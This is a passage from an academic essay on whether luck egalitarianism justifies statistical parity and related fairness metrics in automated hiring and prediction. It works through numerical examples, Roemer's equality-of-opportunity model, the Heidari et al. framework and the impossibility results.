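| Share hired | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The employer hires 50% of Blues and 50% of Reds, which satisfies statistical parity exactly. If it hires every qualified applicant and no one else, it also satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity. But applicants born rich are nine times as likely to get a job as those born poor. If this difference comes from schools and family contacts, a luck egalitarian will object strongly on behalf of poor-born applicants in both groups.

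Now suppose that all 200 applicants had equally good schools, equally helpful parents and the same talents. At eighteen, each was offered a free training course that anyone could have completed, and each understood what it would lead to. Sixty Blues and 40 Reds took the course, and the employer hires those 100 people. The hiring rates of 60% and 40% violate statistical parity, but a luck egalitarian has no objection to them. A luck egalitarian would object to hiring 50 from each group, because ten Blues who did the training would lose their jobs to ten Reds who had turned it down.

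The two cases show that statistical parity neither guarantees what luck egalitarians want nor follows from it. Some notation helps to identify what is missing. Let K stand for the choices a person is responsible for. If nothing unchosen affects hiring, then everyone who made choices k has the same chance of a job, P(D = 1 | K = k), whatever their group. The share of group a that gets jobs is then

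P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(D = 1 | K = k) × P(K = k | A = a)

where the sum runs over all the possible choices. The first term inside the sum is the same for every group. The second is the share of the group that made those choices, and it can differ. To get from luck egalitarianism to statistical parity, we need a reason to think that responsible choices would be equally common in every group.

Even when everyone has an equal chance, equality between groups can leave individuals unequal through luck. Stanford University's *Equality of Outcome*, a page of teaching material, describes a school with ten applicants for every place. If the school holds a lottery, every group can expect the same 10% acceptance rate, however we define the groups, but nine in ten children still miss out through bad luck.

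Temkin (2001) makes a similar point in *Inequality* by comparing two societies in which a few people live much better than everyone else. In one the few are a hereditary aristocracy, and in the other everyone has the same chance at birth of being one of the few. Temkin prefers the second society, but still thinks it unfair that most of its people are worse off through no choice of their own.

### Why groups might choose differently

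The best argument for connecting luck egalitarianism to parity is that large groups with equal potential would not make different choices for no reason. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi set out this argument in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2021) before giving two replies to it. They assume that the groups have the same potential at birth. Two people with the same potential can end up with different abilities because one worked harder. But it seems improbable that one group would just happen to work harder than another. If one group does work harder, something must be causing the difference, and individuals are not responsible for that cause.

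The argument relies on the fact that individual quirks tend to cancel out in large groups. If every Blue and every Red had the same 50% probability of taking the training course, the numbers taking it among 100 Blues and 100 Reds would differ by 20 or more only about 0.6% of the time. With 10,000 people in each group, a gap of 20 percentage points would practically never occur. So if a large gap lasts for years, something about being Blue or Red probably affects who takes the course. Perhaps Reds grew up further from the college, or saw employers turn away their trained parents.

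This makes the second hiring case look unrealistic. If Blues and Reds had the same talents, schools, parents and information, it is hard to explain why so many more Blues took the course. A luck egalitarian who sees a persistent gap between groups has good reason to suspect that some of it is unchosen.

However, an unchosen cause does not always remove responsibility for the result. Suppose a casino opens in one of two similar towns, and more people in that town then lose money gambling. The casino explains the difference, and the residents did not choose its location. But a resident who gambled and lost has still suffered bad option luck if they understood the odds and could easily have stayed at home. Cohen holds that choice comes in degrees, so on his view this resident might have some claim to help, though a weaker one than somebody who lost the same amount in a burglary.

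The argument also gives no way to tell which individuals have been unlucky. In the original example, 40 Blues and 60 Reds are unqualified. Suppose some unchosen cause affects only Reds, and without it only 40 of them would be unqualified, as among Blues. Then 20 of the 60 unqualified Reds are unqualified because of this cause. If an employer hires 50 people from each group, including ten unqualified Reds picked at random, on average only about three of those ten will have been held back by the cause, and about 17 others who were held back will not be hired.

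Finally, the argument applies to any large groups that people did not choose to join. If firstborn children took the course more often than their younger siblings, that difference would also have an unchosen cause. If we kept dividing people into more and more groups, we could end up attributing nearly all differences in effort to luck, and luck egalitarians would then have little reason to distinguish luck from choice. Anyone who uses the argument for ethnicity or gender therefore has to say where these divisions should stop.

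A more modest version treats unequal results as evidence of unequal opportunity. Phillips (2004), in *Defending equality of outcome*, argues that if we take equal opportunity seriously for race and gender, we should expect equal outcomes. Opportunities are harder to measure than outcomes such as who becomes a judge. If few women become judges over several decades, we should doubt that women had the same opportunities as men. Phillips does not think a single statistic can settle the matter, and favours looking at resources, occupations and social roles together.

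Theorists disagree about whether this makes equal outcomes a goal in their own right. Armstrong (2006), in *Debating Opportunities, Outcomes and Democracy*, contrasts Phillips with the political philosopher Iris Marion Young and sides with Phillips. Young thought that equality of opportunity could guide egalitarian politics if people understood it broadly enough, but Phillips does not. A contributor to a 2023 Boston Review forum argues that equal opportunity and equal outcomes largely converge as ideals, because genuinely equal opportunity requires a great deal of equality of outcome.

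The evidential version is more plausible. A lasting gap between groups is a reason to suspect unequal opportunities, but equal results are weak evidence that opportunities are equal. In the case where wealth determined who got jobs, Blues and Reds had identical results even though individuals had unequal opportunities.

### Bedtime stories, inherited disease and preferred work

Hertweck and colleagues reply to the argument with an example about parents reading bedtime stories to their children. Suppose bedtime reading raises children's measured IQ and is more common in some cultures than in others. Some philosophers think inequality from this source is never unjust. If they are right, a group difference can have an unchosen cause and still be just.

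The example is a good reply to people who hold that view but, as Hertweck and colleagues recognise, not to luck egalitarians. Children do not choose whether their parents read to them, so a luck egalitarian will consider the resulting disadvantage unjust. Schools could read to the children who missed out, so this does not imply that parents should stop reading to theirs.

A luck egalitarian need not want statistical parity. Suppose parents read to 70 of 100 Blue children and 50 of 100 Red children. The 30 Blues and 50 Reds whose parents did not read to them have the same complaint. An employer who hires Blues and Reds at equal rates twenty years later may favour a Red who heard a story every night over a Blue who never did.

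In their second reply, Hertweck and colleagues drop the assumption of equal potential. Some populations descend from a few founders and so have high rates of a particular genetic disease. A health service might spend more on testing and treating the people most at risk. Luck egalitarians should approve of this unequal spending, they argue, because it reduces a disadvantage that nobody is responsible for.

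Suppose 20 in every 1,000 Reds and 5 in every 1,000 Blues have the disease, the groups are the same size, and the clinic can test only half of all patients. If it tests half of each group, then for every 1,000 Reds and 1,000 Blues it will miss about ten Reds and two or three Blues. If it tests only Reds, it will miss five Blues. Parity in testing would leave more people untreated, most of them Reds.

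This objection is convincing against parity in how people are treated, but much weaker against equality in how their lives go, since the extra tests are meant to stop Reds from being less healthy than Blues. Luck egalitarians object to unchosen disadvantage whether it comes from genes or from society. They need to assume equal potential only if they want to infer from a gap that schools, employers or other institutions caused it.

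Religious and cultural preferences for certain kinds of work are a harder case. Suppose many Reds belong to a pacifist church, and most local engineering jobs are in arms factories. Fewer Reds than Blues study engineering, and more Reds become teachers. This is partly because of their upbringing, which they did not choose. But if teachers are as well paid and respected as engineers, and these Reds are glad to be teachers, a luck egalitarian has no objection, even though the difference has an unchosen cause.

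The answer changes if Reds avoid engineering because the factories used to turn them away. Their preference is then partly a response to bad treatment, even if those who hold it are now content. In the same forum, Boston Review's *Beyond Choice* warns that trying to make people "better choosers" can obscure the structural character of inequality. Better careers advice for Reds would not help much if the factories still rejected them. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know how Reds fare in other occupations and what happens to those who apply to the factories.

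Employers should also not simply assume that preference explains a gap in selection rates. They usually calculate these rates among applicants, and a preference for other work mostly affects who applies. If 100 Blues and 30 Reds apply and the employer hires half of each, statistical parity holds, even though Blues get 50 jobs and Reds get 15. Preference could still explain a 60 to 40 gap if, for example, Reds who had trained for something else applied anyway.

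### Whether groups matter in themselves

Young defended comparisons between groups in *Equality of Whom?* (2001). A list of individuals from richest to poorest shows how unequal they are but not why, and Young thought we need to know why to judge whether the inequality is unjust. Comparing groups can reveal what she called structural inequality, in which people's social positions combine to give them fewer options than others have. She compared this to a birdcage, where no single wire would stop the bird from leaving but all the wires together do. A Red applicant might overcome any one of a poor school, a long commute or a lack of contacts, but not all three.

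Temkin thinks that the proper objects of moral concern are individuals, not groups. On his view, the worst-off person has the most to complain about and the best-off person has nothing, whatever groups they belong to. He writes that most people who hear he works on inequality immediately ask which groups he means, such as blacks and whites or women and men. He accepts that people discriminate against groups, and that governments may need to focus on groups for political and practical reasons, but he holds that the ultimate concern is for the individual members.

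His view has definite consequences for redistribution between blacks and whites:

| Transfer | Temkin's view, as far as equality is concerned |
|---|---|
| From better-off whites to worse-off blacks | In favour |
| From better-off blacks to worse-off blacks | In favour |
| From better-off blacks to worse-off whites | In favour |
| From worse-off whites to better-off blacks | Opposed, except perhaps for indirect long-term reasons |

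A transfer from a poor white person to a rich black person would narrow the gap between the group averages but increase the inequality between the two people. Statistical parity in hiring can have the same effect, because an employer can meet it by hiring the most privileged members of the disadvantaged group.

For example, suppose that 80 Blues and 80 Reds apply, and that the employer hires 90% of applicants born rich and 10% of those born poor, regardless of colour. Of the Blues, 50 were born rich and 30 poor, so 45 + 3 = 48 of them get jobs, or 60%. Of the Reds, 30 were born rich and 50 poor, so 27 + 5 = 32 get jobs, or 40%. The gap arises entirely because more Reds were born poor.

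If better schools gave applicants born rich and applicants born poor the same 50% chance, Blues and Reds would each get 40 jobs without any rule about colour. If the employer instead had to hire 40 from each group, it could dismiss the three Blues it had hired who were born poor and five who were born rich, and hire the three remaining Reds born rich and five born poor. It would then still hire 70 of the 80 applicants born rich and only 10 of the 80 born poor, compared with 72 and 8 before.

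Young could reply that being born poor is also a social position, so her approach would identify the problem in this example too. She could add that colour may matter in ways that hiring rates do not capture. Oxford University Press' *Key Thinker*, a short profile of Young, says that in her view social processes subordinate groups and so affect all their members. A rich Red who gets the job may still find that shop assistants follow her around and landlords ignore her calls.

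Young also thought that groups matter morally only through what happens to the people in them, which narrows the disagreement. *Social groups and normative individualism* similarly holds that we cannot explain social injustice without mentioning groups, but that it would be odd to treat a group as suffering injustice apart from any individual. Doing so could also lump together people with very different interests and experiences.

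The same dispute exists in public health. Epidemiologists usually compare health between social groups, and some think that only differences between such groups are unfair. Eyal (2018) disagrees in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology*, arguing that group inequalities may be bad because of their causes or effects but not in themselves, although there are several good reasons to measure them.

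Temkin and Eyal better explain who has a complaint, while Young better explains how to find its cause. Neither account leads directly to a parity metric. *Equality*, an essay on the website Political Concepts that builds on Young's work, explains that a structural view of inequality considers the social relations that produce a gap as well as the gap itself. An employer who hires 50 Blues and 50 Reds has changed the result without changing the schools, housing or contacts that led to the original 60 and 40.

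### Parity as a goal and as a warning sign

An employer can treat parity as a goal and adjust its decisions until the rates are equal, or treat a departure from parity as a warning sign and investigate the cause. The argument that group differences have unchosen causes supports investigating much better than adjusting, because it gives the employer a reason to suspect bad luck but does not establish who suffered it or what would remedy it.

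American employment guidelines use the four-fifths rule as a warning sign, since an employer can still justify a gap. In practice, the rule can become a goal. Hertweck and colleagues cite a finding by Raghavan and colleagues that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint. They also mention AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for auditing predictive models, whose online demonstration counts statistical parity as satisfied if a model passes the four-fifths rule.

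Selection rates become less informative once a vendor adjusts its software to pass a check on them. Suppose a test underrates Reds because it contains vocabulary that few of them know and the job does not require. An employer that sees a gap in selection rates might examine the questions and remove the faulty ones. If the vendor has already lowered the pass mark for Reds until enough of them pass, the employer sees no gap and has less reason to look. The faulty questions stay in the test, which still ranks Reds who know the vocabulary above equally able Reds who do not.

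A warning sign can also be wrong. The employer whose applicants freely accepted or declined the training course would fail the four-fifths rule, but an investigation should clear it. The employer who hires almost entirely from rich families would pass, so nobody would investigate unless they also compared applicants by family background.

### How much inequality lies between groups

Economists can measure how much of an inequality lies between groups and how much lies within them. For hiring, we can use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If each person hired counts as 1, each person rejected counts as 0, and the employer hires half of all applicants, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25.

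In the original example, the employer hires 60% of Blues and 40% of Reds, so each group's rate is 0.1 away from the mean. The variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01, which is 4% of the total. The other 96% lies between people of the same colour. In the example with equal numbers of rich-born and poor-born applicants in each group, parental wealth accounts for 0.4² = 0.16, or 64%, of the variance, and colour accounts for none.

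The gap between Blues and Reds matters even if its share of the inequality is 4%, since a Blue is still one and a half times as likely as a Red to get a job. But an employer could eliminate the gap and leave nearly all the inequality between individuals in place.

Economists who study inequality of opportunity apply the same idea to income. They sort people by circumstances they did not choose, such as their parents' education, their birthplace and their sex, and calculate the average income of each resulting group. They then measure how much inequality would remain if everyone earned their group's average. One common measure is the mean log deviation:

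M = (1/N) Σ ln(μ / y_i)

Here N is the number of people, μ is their average income and y_i is the income of person i. M is zero if everyone has the same income. It divides exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

M = Σ (n_g/N) ln(μ / μ_g) + Σ (n_g/N) M_g

where n_g is the size of group g, μ_g is its average income and M_g is the inequality inside it. The first sum is the inequality between groups. Divided by M, it gives the share of inequality that goes with the chosen circumstances.

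For example, suppose a country consists of four groups of equal size. Blues born rich earn $70,000 on average, Blues born poor $40,000, Reds born rich $60,000 and Reds born poor $30,000. Within each group, half the people earn 50% more than the average and half earn 50% less. How much inequality we find between groups depends on how we sort people.

| People sorted by | Share of inequality between groups | Share within groups |
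|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Parents' wealth | 24% | 76% |
| Both | 27% | 73% |

Blues earn $10,000 more than Reds on average, but colour accounts for very little of the inequality. Sorting people by a further circumstance can never reduce the share of inequality between groups, and usually increases it. With good data, that share is therefore best read as the minimum amount of inequality associated with unchosen circumstances. The rest includes the effects of talent, illness, chance and any circumstances the survey left out, as well as choice.

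The share can be much larger when the groups are countries. Milanovic estimates that country accounts for most of the variation in incomes worldwide. Even if that share falls below half by the mid-2030s, as Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues project, country would account for far more of the inequality than colour does in the example. The argument for parity treats nationality, ethnicity, religion and gender alike, but equalising averages between groups could remove most of the inequality in one setting and hardly any in another.

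### Gaps that separate parity tests can hide

An employer can satisfy statistical parity for ethnicity and for gender separately and still treat some combinations of the two very differently. Suppose it hires 100 of 200 applicants as follows.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 41 of 90 (46%) | 49 of 90 (54%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Red | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
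| Total | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The employer hires Blues and Reds at the same rate, and men and women at the same rate, but hires only one of the ten Red women. The high rate for Red men offsets this in the comparison by colour, and the slightly higher rate for Blue women offsets it in the comparison by gender. Binns gives black women as an example of a group whose disadvantage separate tests can miss, and reports that researchers call the problem "fairness gerrymandering".

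Temkin's work suggests why this pattern seems especially unfair. He observes that harmful treatment often offends us most when it falls on a few people while nearly everyone else does well. He suspects this is partly why people took so long to recognise discrimination against women, who are half the population. Red women are only 5% of the applicants in the example, so their treatment is the kind that would trouble us most if we noticed it.

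Testing every combination of groups is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Six ethnic groups, eight religions, ten nationalities and three genders produce 1,440 combinations (6 × 8 × 10 × 3). If 10,000 people apply, each combination contains about seven applicants on average.

Rates for such small groups are unreliable. Suppose every applicant has the same 50% chance of a job and every combination contains exactly seven people. The employer then has a 16/128, or 12.5%, chance of hiring at most one or at least six of the seven. About 180 of the 1,440 combinations would therefore have a hiring rate below 15% or above 85% by chance. Binns mentions the related danger of overfitting, in which researchers fit a model to accidental patterns in their data that do not recur among new applicants.

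Smaller groups also make it harder to say what parity is for. If we kept dividing until each group contained one person, equal rates would mean hiring everyone or nobody. Luck egalitarians have a principled place to stop, because they can divide people by unchosen circumstances and leave differences in choice within each group. But they would then have to include parental wealth and schooling as well as ethnicity and gender. They would also need a way to compare the choices of people who grew up in different circumstances. John Roemer attempts this in his model by ranking each person's effort against the effort of others with the same background.

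## Models that turn the principle into fairness metrics

Economists have tried to state equality of opportunity precisely enough to measure it. In John Roemer's model, how well a person does depends on circumstances and effort. Circumstances are the factors the person should not be held accountable for, and effort is everything else, even what we would not ordinarily call effort. People with the same circumstances form a type, which might be all Reds or only Reds whose parents were poor. A policy, such as a hiring rule, gives each person some amount of utility, meaning whatever good is at stake.

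The model does not specify which factors are circumstances. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), who apply the model to automated decisions in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, write that Roemer suggested each society decide this democratically.

### Comparing people by rank within their type

Circumstances affect effort too. Suppose the typical Blue studies 14 hours a week for a qualification and the typical Red studies 10, because Reds live further from the college. A Red who studies 12 hours studies less than most Blues but more than most Reds. Roemer argued that the distribution of effort within a type, a group of people who share the same circumstances, is a fact about the type for which no individual member is responsible. He therefore measured people's effort by their rank within their own type. Someone with an effort rank of 0.9 tries harder than 90% of their type.

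Heidari and colleagues contrast this with an idea from Rawls called fair equality of opportunity. It is separate from the difference principle, and it says that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever family they come from. Let F(u | c, e) be the share of people of type c with effort e who end up with utility u or less. Rawlsian equality of opportunity holds if, for any two types c and c′ and every level of effort e,

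F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

for every u. Luck egalitarian equality of opportunity replaces the level of effort with the effort rank π, which runs from 0 to 1:

F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π)

Four applicants illustrate the difference. Gender is the circumstance, and years of education measure effort.

| | Years of education | Rank within gender |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | First of the women |
| Anna | 3 | Second of the women |
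| Bob | 5 | Second of the men |
| Ben | 7 | First of the men |

Under the Rawlsian condition, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects because they have the same education. Under the luck egalitarian condition, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, and Anna the same as Bob, so Bob may get a worse job than Alice even though they spent equally long in education.

Whether that is fair to Bob depends on why the men have two more years of education on average. If colleges turned women away, Alice's five years may well show as much determination as Ben's seven. If the women had the same chances and more of them preferred to start work early, Bob has a good complaint. Ranking within types attributes the whole difference between types to circumstances and every difference within a type to the individual. So if Anna left school because she was ill, her illness lowers her rank. Dividing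 people into finer types, such as women with and without a long illness, reduces this error, but it still attributes the whole difference between types to circumstances.

A further difficulty is how to choose between people from different types. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) call this an apples and oranges problem, because the method ranks people within each type but does not rank the best of one type against the best of another. If there is one job, Alice and Ben are tied, and an employer could toss a coin. But the employer may need someone with seven years of training. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in better circumstances.

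### From equal ranks to equal hiring rates

Roemer's method leads to statistical parity if the good at stake is the decision itself. Suppose that protected attributes define the types, and let q(π) be the chance of a job for someone with rank π. On the luck egalitarian condition, this chance is the same in every group. Ranks are also spread evenly in every group, because a tenth of any group always falls in its own top tenth. The share of group a that gets jobs is therefore the plain average of q over all ranks:

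P(D = 1 | A = a) = ∫ q(π) dπ, with π running from 0 to 1

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the group, so every group has the same hiring rate.

Suppose, for example, that an employer gives applicants these chances whatever their colour.

| Rank within own colour | Chance of a job | Expected hires among 100 Blues | Expected hires among 100 Reds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 100% | 20 | 20 |
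| Second fifth | 80% | 16 | 16 |
| Middle fifth | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth fifth | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Bottom fifth | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50% | 50 | 50 |

People who try harder do better, yet Blues and Reds get the same number of jobs. The argument for parity lacked a reason to think that responsible choices are equally common in every group, and the derivation supplies one, but only by definition. If we measure responsible effort by rank, each group must have the same amount of it, whatever its members did.

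In the free training course example, all 200 applicants could have completed the course equally easily, but only 60 Blues and 40 Reds took it. A Blue in the middle of the Blue ranking took it, and a Red in the middle of the Red ranking did not. Comparing them by rank treats them as having made the same effort, even though they made different choices. A luck egalitarian who believes that the applicants chose freely should therefore not treat colour as a circumstance in this case. The strength of the derivation depends on the evidence that circumstances caused the gap.

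Whether Blues and Reds are hired at equal rates also depends on how the types are defined. If each type combines a colour with a level of parental wealth, equal ranks lead to equal hiring rates in every type, and therefore for Blues and Reds overall. If parental wealth alone defines the types, the rates for Blues and Reds can differ. For example, Blues may rank higher than Reds among both the rich-born and the poor-born, and get more jobs as a result.

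An employer can satisfy statistical parity and still violate luck egalitarian equality of opportunity. It could hire the 50 highest-ranked Blues and the 50 lowest-ranked Reds. Both groups would have a hiring rate of 50%, but the hardest-working Red would have no chance of a job, while the hardest-working Blue would be certain of one. Statistical parity requires only that the average chance be equal across groups, while luck egalitarian equality of opportunity requires the chance to be equal at every rank. An auditor who finds unequal hiring rates can still conclude that, given these types, the employer has violated the luck egalitarian condition.

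### Actual and effort-based utility

Heidari and colleagues connect equality of opportunity to fairness metrics in a different way. They start from the fact that predictive models make mistakes, some of which help the people concerned and some of which harm them. They give each person two quantities. Effort-based utility is what the person ought to get, considering only the factors they are accountable for, and actual utility is what they do get. Advantage is the difference:

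advantage = actual utility − effort-based utility

For example, if an employee's experience and education merit a salary of $50,000 and a model assigns $55,000, the employee has an advantage of $5,000. On this approach, people with equal effort-based utility should have the same prospect of gaining or losing from the model's errors, regardless of their group.

Each fairness metric then corresponds to a way of defining the two utilities. In the table, D is the decision (or the prediction that leads to it) and Y is the true outcome, both coded as 0 or 1. Accuracy parity holds when the share of wrong predictions is the same in every group.

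| Metric | Effort-based utility | Actual utility | Kind of equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | The same for everyone (say 0) | (D − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone (say 1) | D | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | Y | D | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | D | Y | Luck egalitarian |

The proof for equalised odds is short. Actual utility is D and effort-based utility is Y, so a person's advantage is D − Y. The Rawlsian condition says that among people with the same effort-based utility y, the distribution of advantage must be the same in any two groups a and b:

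P(D − Y ≤ u | Y = y, A = a) = P(D − Y ≤ u | Y = y, A = b)

Since Y equals y for everyone in this comparison, D − Y ≤ u means the same as D ≤ u + y. Subtracting y shifts every value by the same amount, so the distribution of D itself must be the same in both groups. D can only be 0 or 1, so this amounts to

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b)

for y = 1 and y = 0, which is the definition of equalised odds. The steps also work in reverse, so the two conditions are equivalent.

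In the hiring example, the perfect predictor gives everyone an advantage of 0, because every qualified applicant gets a job and nobody else does. If the employer instead hires 50 from each group, ten qualified Blues have an advantage of −1 and ten unqualified Reds have an advantage of +1. Whether this is unfair depends on whether people are accountable for being qualified, which the proof assumes. Heidari and colleagues warn that true outcomes may reflect past injustice, and that nobody should use equalised odds on the basis of the proof without first examining this assumption.

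To get statistical parity, we replace Y with a constant. Everyone then has the same effort-based utility, so the only comparison is between all Blues and all Reds. The moral assumption is that all applicants have an equal claim to the job, whether or not they are qualified and however hard they tried. This is very different from the assumption about ranks, which allows that hard-working applicants may have better chances than lazy ones. Giving everyone an equal claim is closer to equality of outcome, and Heidari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that statistical parity can be read that way.

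Their example of when the assumption might hold is less convincing. They imagine an invasive medical examination that benefits patients who have a disease and harms those who do not, and they suppose that all patients have an equal claim to the right treatment. But then patients benefit when the decision fits their condition, not whenever they are examined. If a correct decision has a utility of 1 and a wrong one −1, groups have the same distribution of advantage when they have the same error rate, so the example supports accuracy parity.

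Heidari and colleagues also point out a problem with accuracy parity. It counts overpaying an employee and underpaying one as equal errors, so a company could overpay Blues and underpay Reds equally often and still satisfy the metric.

### Why predictive parity comes out as luck egalitarian

The table lists predictive parity as the luck egalitarian metric, whereas equal ranks led to statistical parity. The results differ because they use different definitions of benefit, effort, and "rank".

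In the derivation from ranks, the benefit was the decision. For predictive parity, Heidari and colleagues treat the true outcome as the benefit and the prediction as the measure of what people are accountable for. The Rawlsian condition rules this out because it requires effort to be independent of the model. Heidari and colleagues therefore use Roemer's version, which allows effort to depend on the policy.

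They give examples in which these assumptions are reasonable. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, and treats equally drunk drivers alike even if only one has an accident, since the accident is largely bad luck. A prediction of risk can therefore be a better measure of accountability than the outcome. Another example is an online course with a hard oral exam, where anyone who fails must wait a year to try again. Software predicts from each student's study habits whether they will pass, and students use the prediction to decide when to take the exam. Passing is the benefit, while the prediction has no value in itself and reflects how the student has studied. A fair predictor's "pass" predictions should then be equally reliable for every group.

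Hiring rarely works like this. Applicants want the job, which is D. If the employer's prediction depends on their schooling, it is a poor measure of what they are responsible for. A luck egalitarian who accepts the proof therefore has no reason to ask an employer for predictive parity.

The proof also departs from Roemer's usual method of ranking people. Because a prediction can only be 0 or 1, the proof treats the two predictions as the only ranks and compares people who have the same prediction. Suppose the model predicts that 60 of 100 Blues and 40 of 100 Reds are qualified. By Roemer's method, the Blue in the middle of the Blue ranking and the Red in the middle of the Red ranking have the same rank. In the proof they have different ranks, because the Blue has a positive prediction and the Red has a negative one. The two methods agree only if the model already satisfies statistical parity,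 meaning that it makes positive predictions at the same rate for both groups.

The derivation from ranks also equalised the chance of a job without subtracting what the applicant merited. This makes no difference under the Rawlsian condition, which compares people with the same effort-based utility, but it can matter for people who share only a rank. "Luck egalitarian" in the table is therefore best read as a formal label, meaning that effort may depend on the policy in the model. The label does not show that people who object to bad luck should prefer predictive parity.

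### An illustration with invented utilities

Heidari and colleagues also propose a new measure of fairness. Outside simple yes-or-no decisions, it is usually impossible to do the best for every rank at once, so they follow one of Roemer's suggestions and average over the ranks, which removes the need to work out anyone's rank. Their method maximises the average utility of the worst-off group, subject to a limit on prediction error. It no longer requires equality, since it allows gaps that benefit the worst-off group.

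They tested the method on 1,994 American communities, using 101 facts about each, such as average income and police numbers, to predict its rate of violent crime. They chose crime predictions because these might affect policing, house prices and business investment. One group consisted of communities in which African American, Hispanic and Asian residents together made up more than half of the population, and the other of mostly white communities. They rescaled the crime figures from 0 to 1 so that higher numbers meant less crime. If y is the actual figure and p the predicted one, a community's utility was

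- 1 + 0.5py − 0.5p in mostly white communities
- 1 + 3py + 2p − y in the others

For comparison, Heidari and colleagues used an earlier method that narrows the gaps between groups in how far predictions are too high or too low. It soon brought those gaps close to zero, but the worst-off group had much lower average utility than under the new method. They conclude that enforcing a metric whose moral assumptions do not hold can be devastating for disadvantaged people.

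The utility functions, which the paper describes as "made up for illustration purposes only", strongly influence the result. Suppose the model raises its prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 for two communities, one from each group, in which y is 0.5. Under these functions, the mostly white community loses 0.025 in utility and the other gains 0.35. A method that aims at utility can exploit this difference, unlike one that aims at equal errors. The experiment therefore gives a useful warning that equal errors and equal welfare are distinct, and that one can occur without the other, but it provides no evidence that this happens in any actual community.

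### The impossibility results as a clash of moral assumptions

When base rates differ, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) give an example in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. A teacher grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students, and a perfectly accurate test later determines which papers deserved an A.

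| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| A grades that were correct | 2 of 3 (67%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| B grades that were correct | 200 of 300 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Papers deserving an A that got one | 2 of 102 (2%) | 200 of 201 (99.5%) |
| Papers deserving a B that got an A | 1 of 201 (0.5%) | 100 of 102 (98%) |

The teacher satisfies predictive parity because the grades are equally reliable for both religions. But a Buddhist who writes an excellent paper almost never gets an A, and a Muslim who writes a mediocre one almost always gets one.

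Heidari and colleagues interpret the impossibility results as a conflict between moral assumptions. Someone who asks for equalised odds assumes that people with the same true outcome are equally accountable, while someone who asks for predictive parity assumes this about people with the same prediction. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both metrics. The teacher example supports their view, because students benefit from the grade and are accountable for the quality of the paper. The relevant metric is therefore equalised odds, and equally reliable grades would not justify violating it.

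This reading works less well for COMPAS. Detention harms defendants, so the relevant utility is the decision itself, which rules out the assumptions behind predictive parity. But equalised odds would require us to hold people accountable for crimes they have not yet committed. The dispute may persist because neither set of assumptions fits the case. If so, a court cannot work out which metric to drop just from a proof that they conflict.

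A more recent debate is about whether the conflict has to last. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, is cautiously optimistic because the conflict depends on unequal base rates, and collective efforts can reduce the inequalities that produce them. Suppose better schools raised the number of qualified Reds from 40 to 60 in every 100, the same as for Blues. An imperfect predictor that selected 54 of the 60 qualified applicants and 4 of the 40 unqualified ones in each group would satisfy equalised odds, predictive parity and statistical parity together.

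Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, reply that feasibility is an important but limited consideration. They explain Sahlgren's argument by distinguishing hard constraints, such as the laws of logic, from soft ones, such as economic costs and political resistance. The theorem is a hard constraint, but unequal base rates are a soft one. Sahlgren also suggests using models in restricted local settings, where base rates are more likely to match. Erman and colleagues accept that this is often easier, but ask when equal base rates matter. They probably matter between men and women, but probably not between people with different shoe sizes. It might also be better to accept some inequality in base rates in exchange for a model that more people can use.

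A luck egalitarian has a further reason to distinguish Sahlgren's two proposals. Improving schools for Reds removes some of the bad luck that produced the gap, whereas restricting a bank's model to a district where Blues and Reds already repay at the same rate can satisfy every metric without making anybody better off. The metrics would be the same in either case, so equal base rates are worth pursuing only if achieving them reduces unchosen disadvantage.

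### Whether proofs hide the moral choices

Arif Khan and colleagues agree that equality of opportunity is the right principle for comparing metrics but object to turning moral reasoning into proofs. They think this obscures the views people need to be able to state and defend when they choose a metric.

They also think the usual formulas misrepresent Rawls. Fair equality of opportunity means giving children with the same talent and ambition the same chances to develop, and it is too late to do that when a model is deciding whom to hire. Researchers have reinterpreted the idea as a rule for judging adults by their talent and motivation. This reinterpretation leads to statistical parity only if researchers also assume that talent and motivation are equally common in every group.

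Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate effort from circumstances. Their example is a talented child in a circus family who practises acrobatics, gets extra coaching because of that talent, and then practises harder. The child's success depends on both effort and luck, and no calculation can divide it between them. They add that families passing on a trade becomes a serious problem only when background gives some people an advantage in almost every field or shuts others out of most of them.

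They would have decision-makers choose a balance between rewarding the relevant qualifications people already have and spreading chances to gain qualifications. They call the first aim formal equality of opportunity and the second substantive equality of opportunity. They see the impossibility results as an ordinary conflict between these values, and think some situations call for more of one than the other. A law firm, for example, might consider only certified paralegals, choose among them by lottery, and train the people it hires.

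If the employer in the Blues and Reds example uses this lottery to fill 50 jobs from the 100 qualified applicants, it will hire 30 Blues and 20 Reds on average. Each qualified person has the same 50% chance and unqualified people have none, so the lottery satisfies equalised odds on average but not statistical parity. It spreads opportunities more widely among qualified people, but does nothing for those who never had a chance to qualify.

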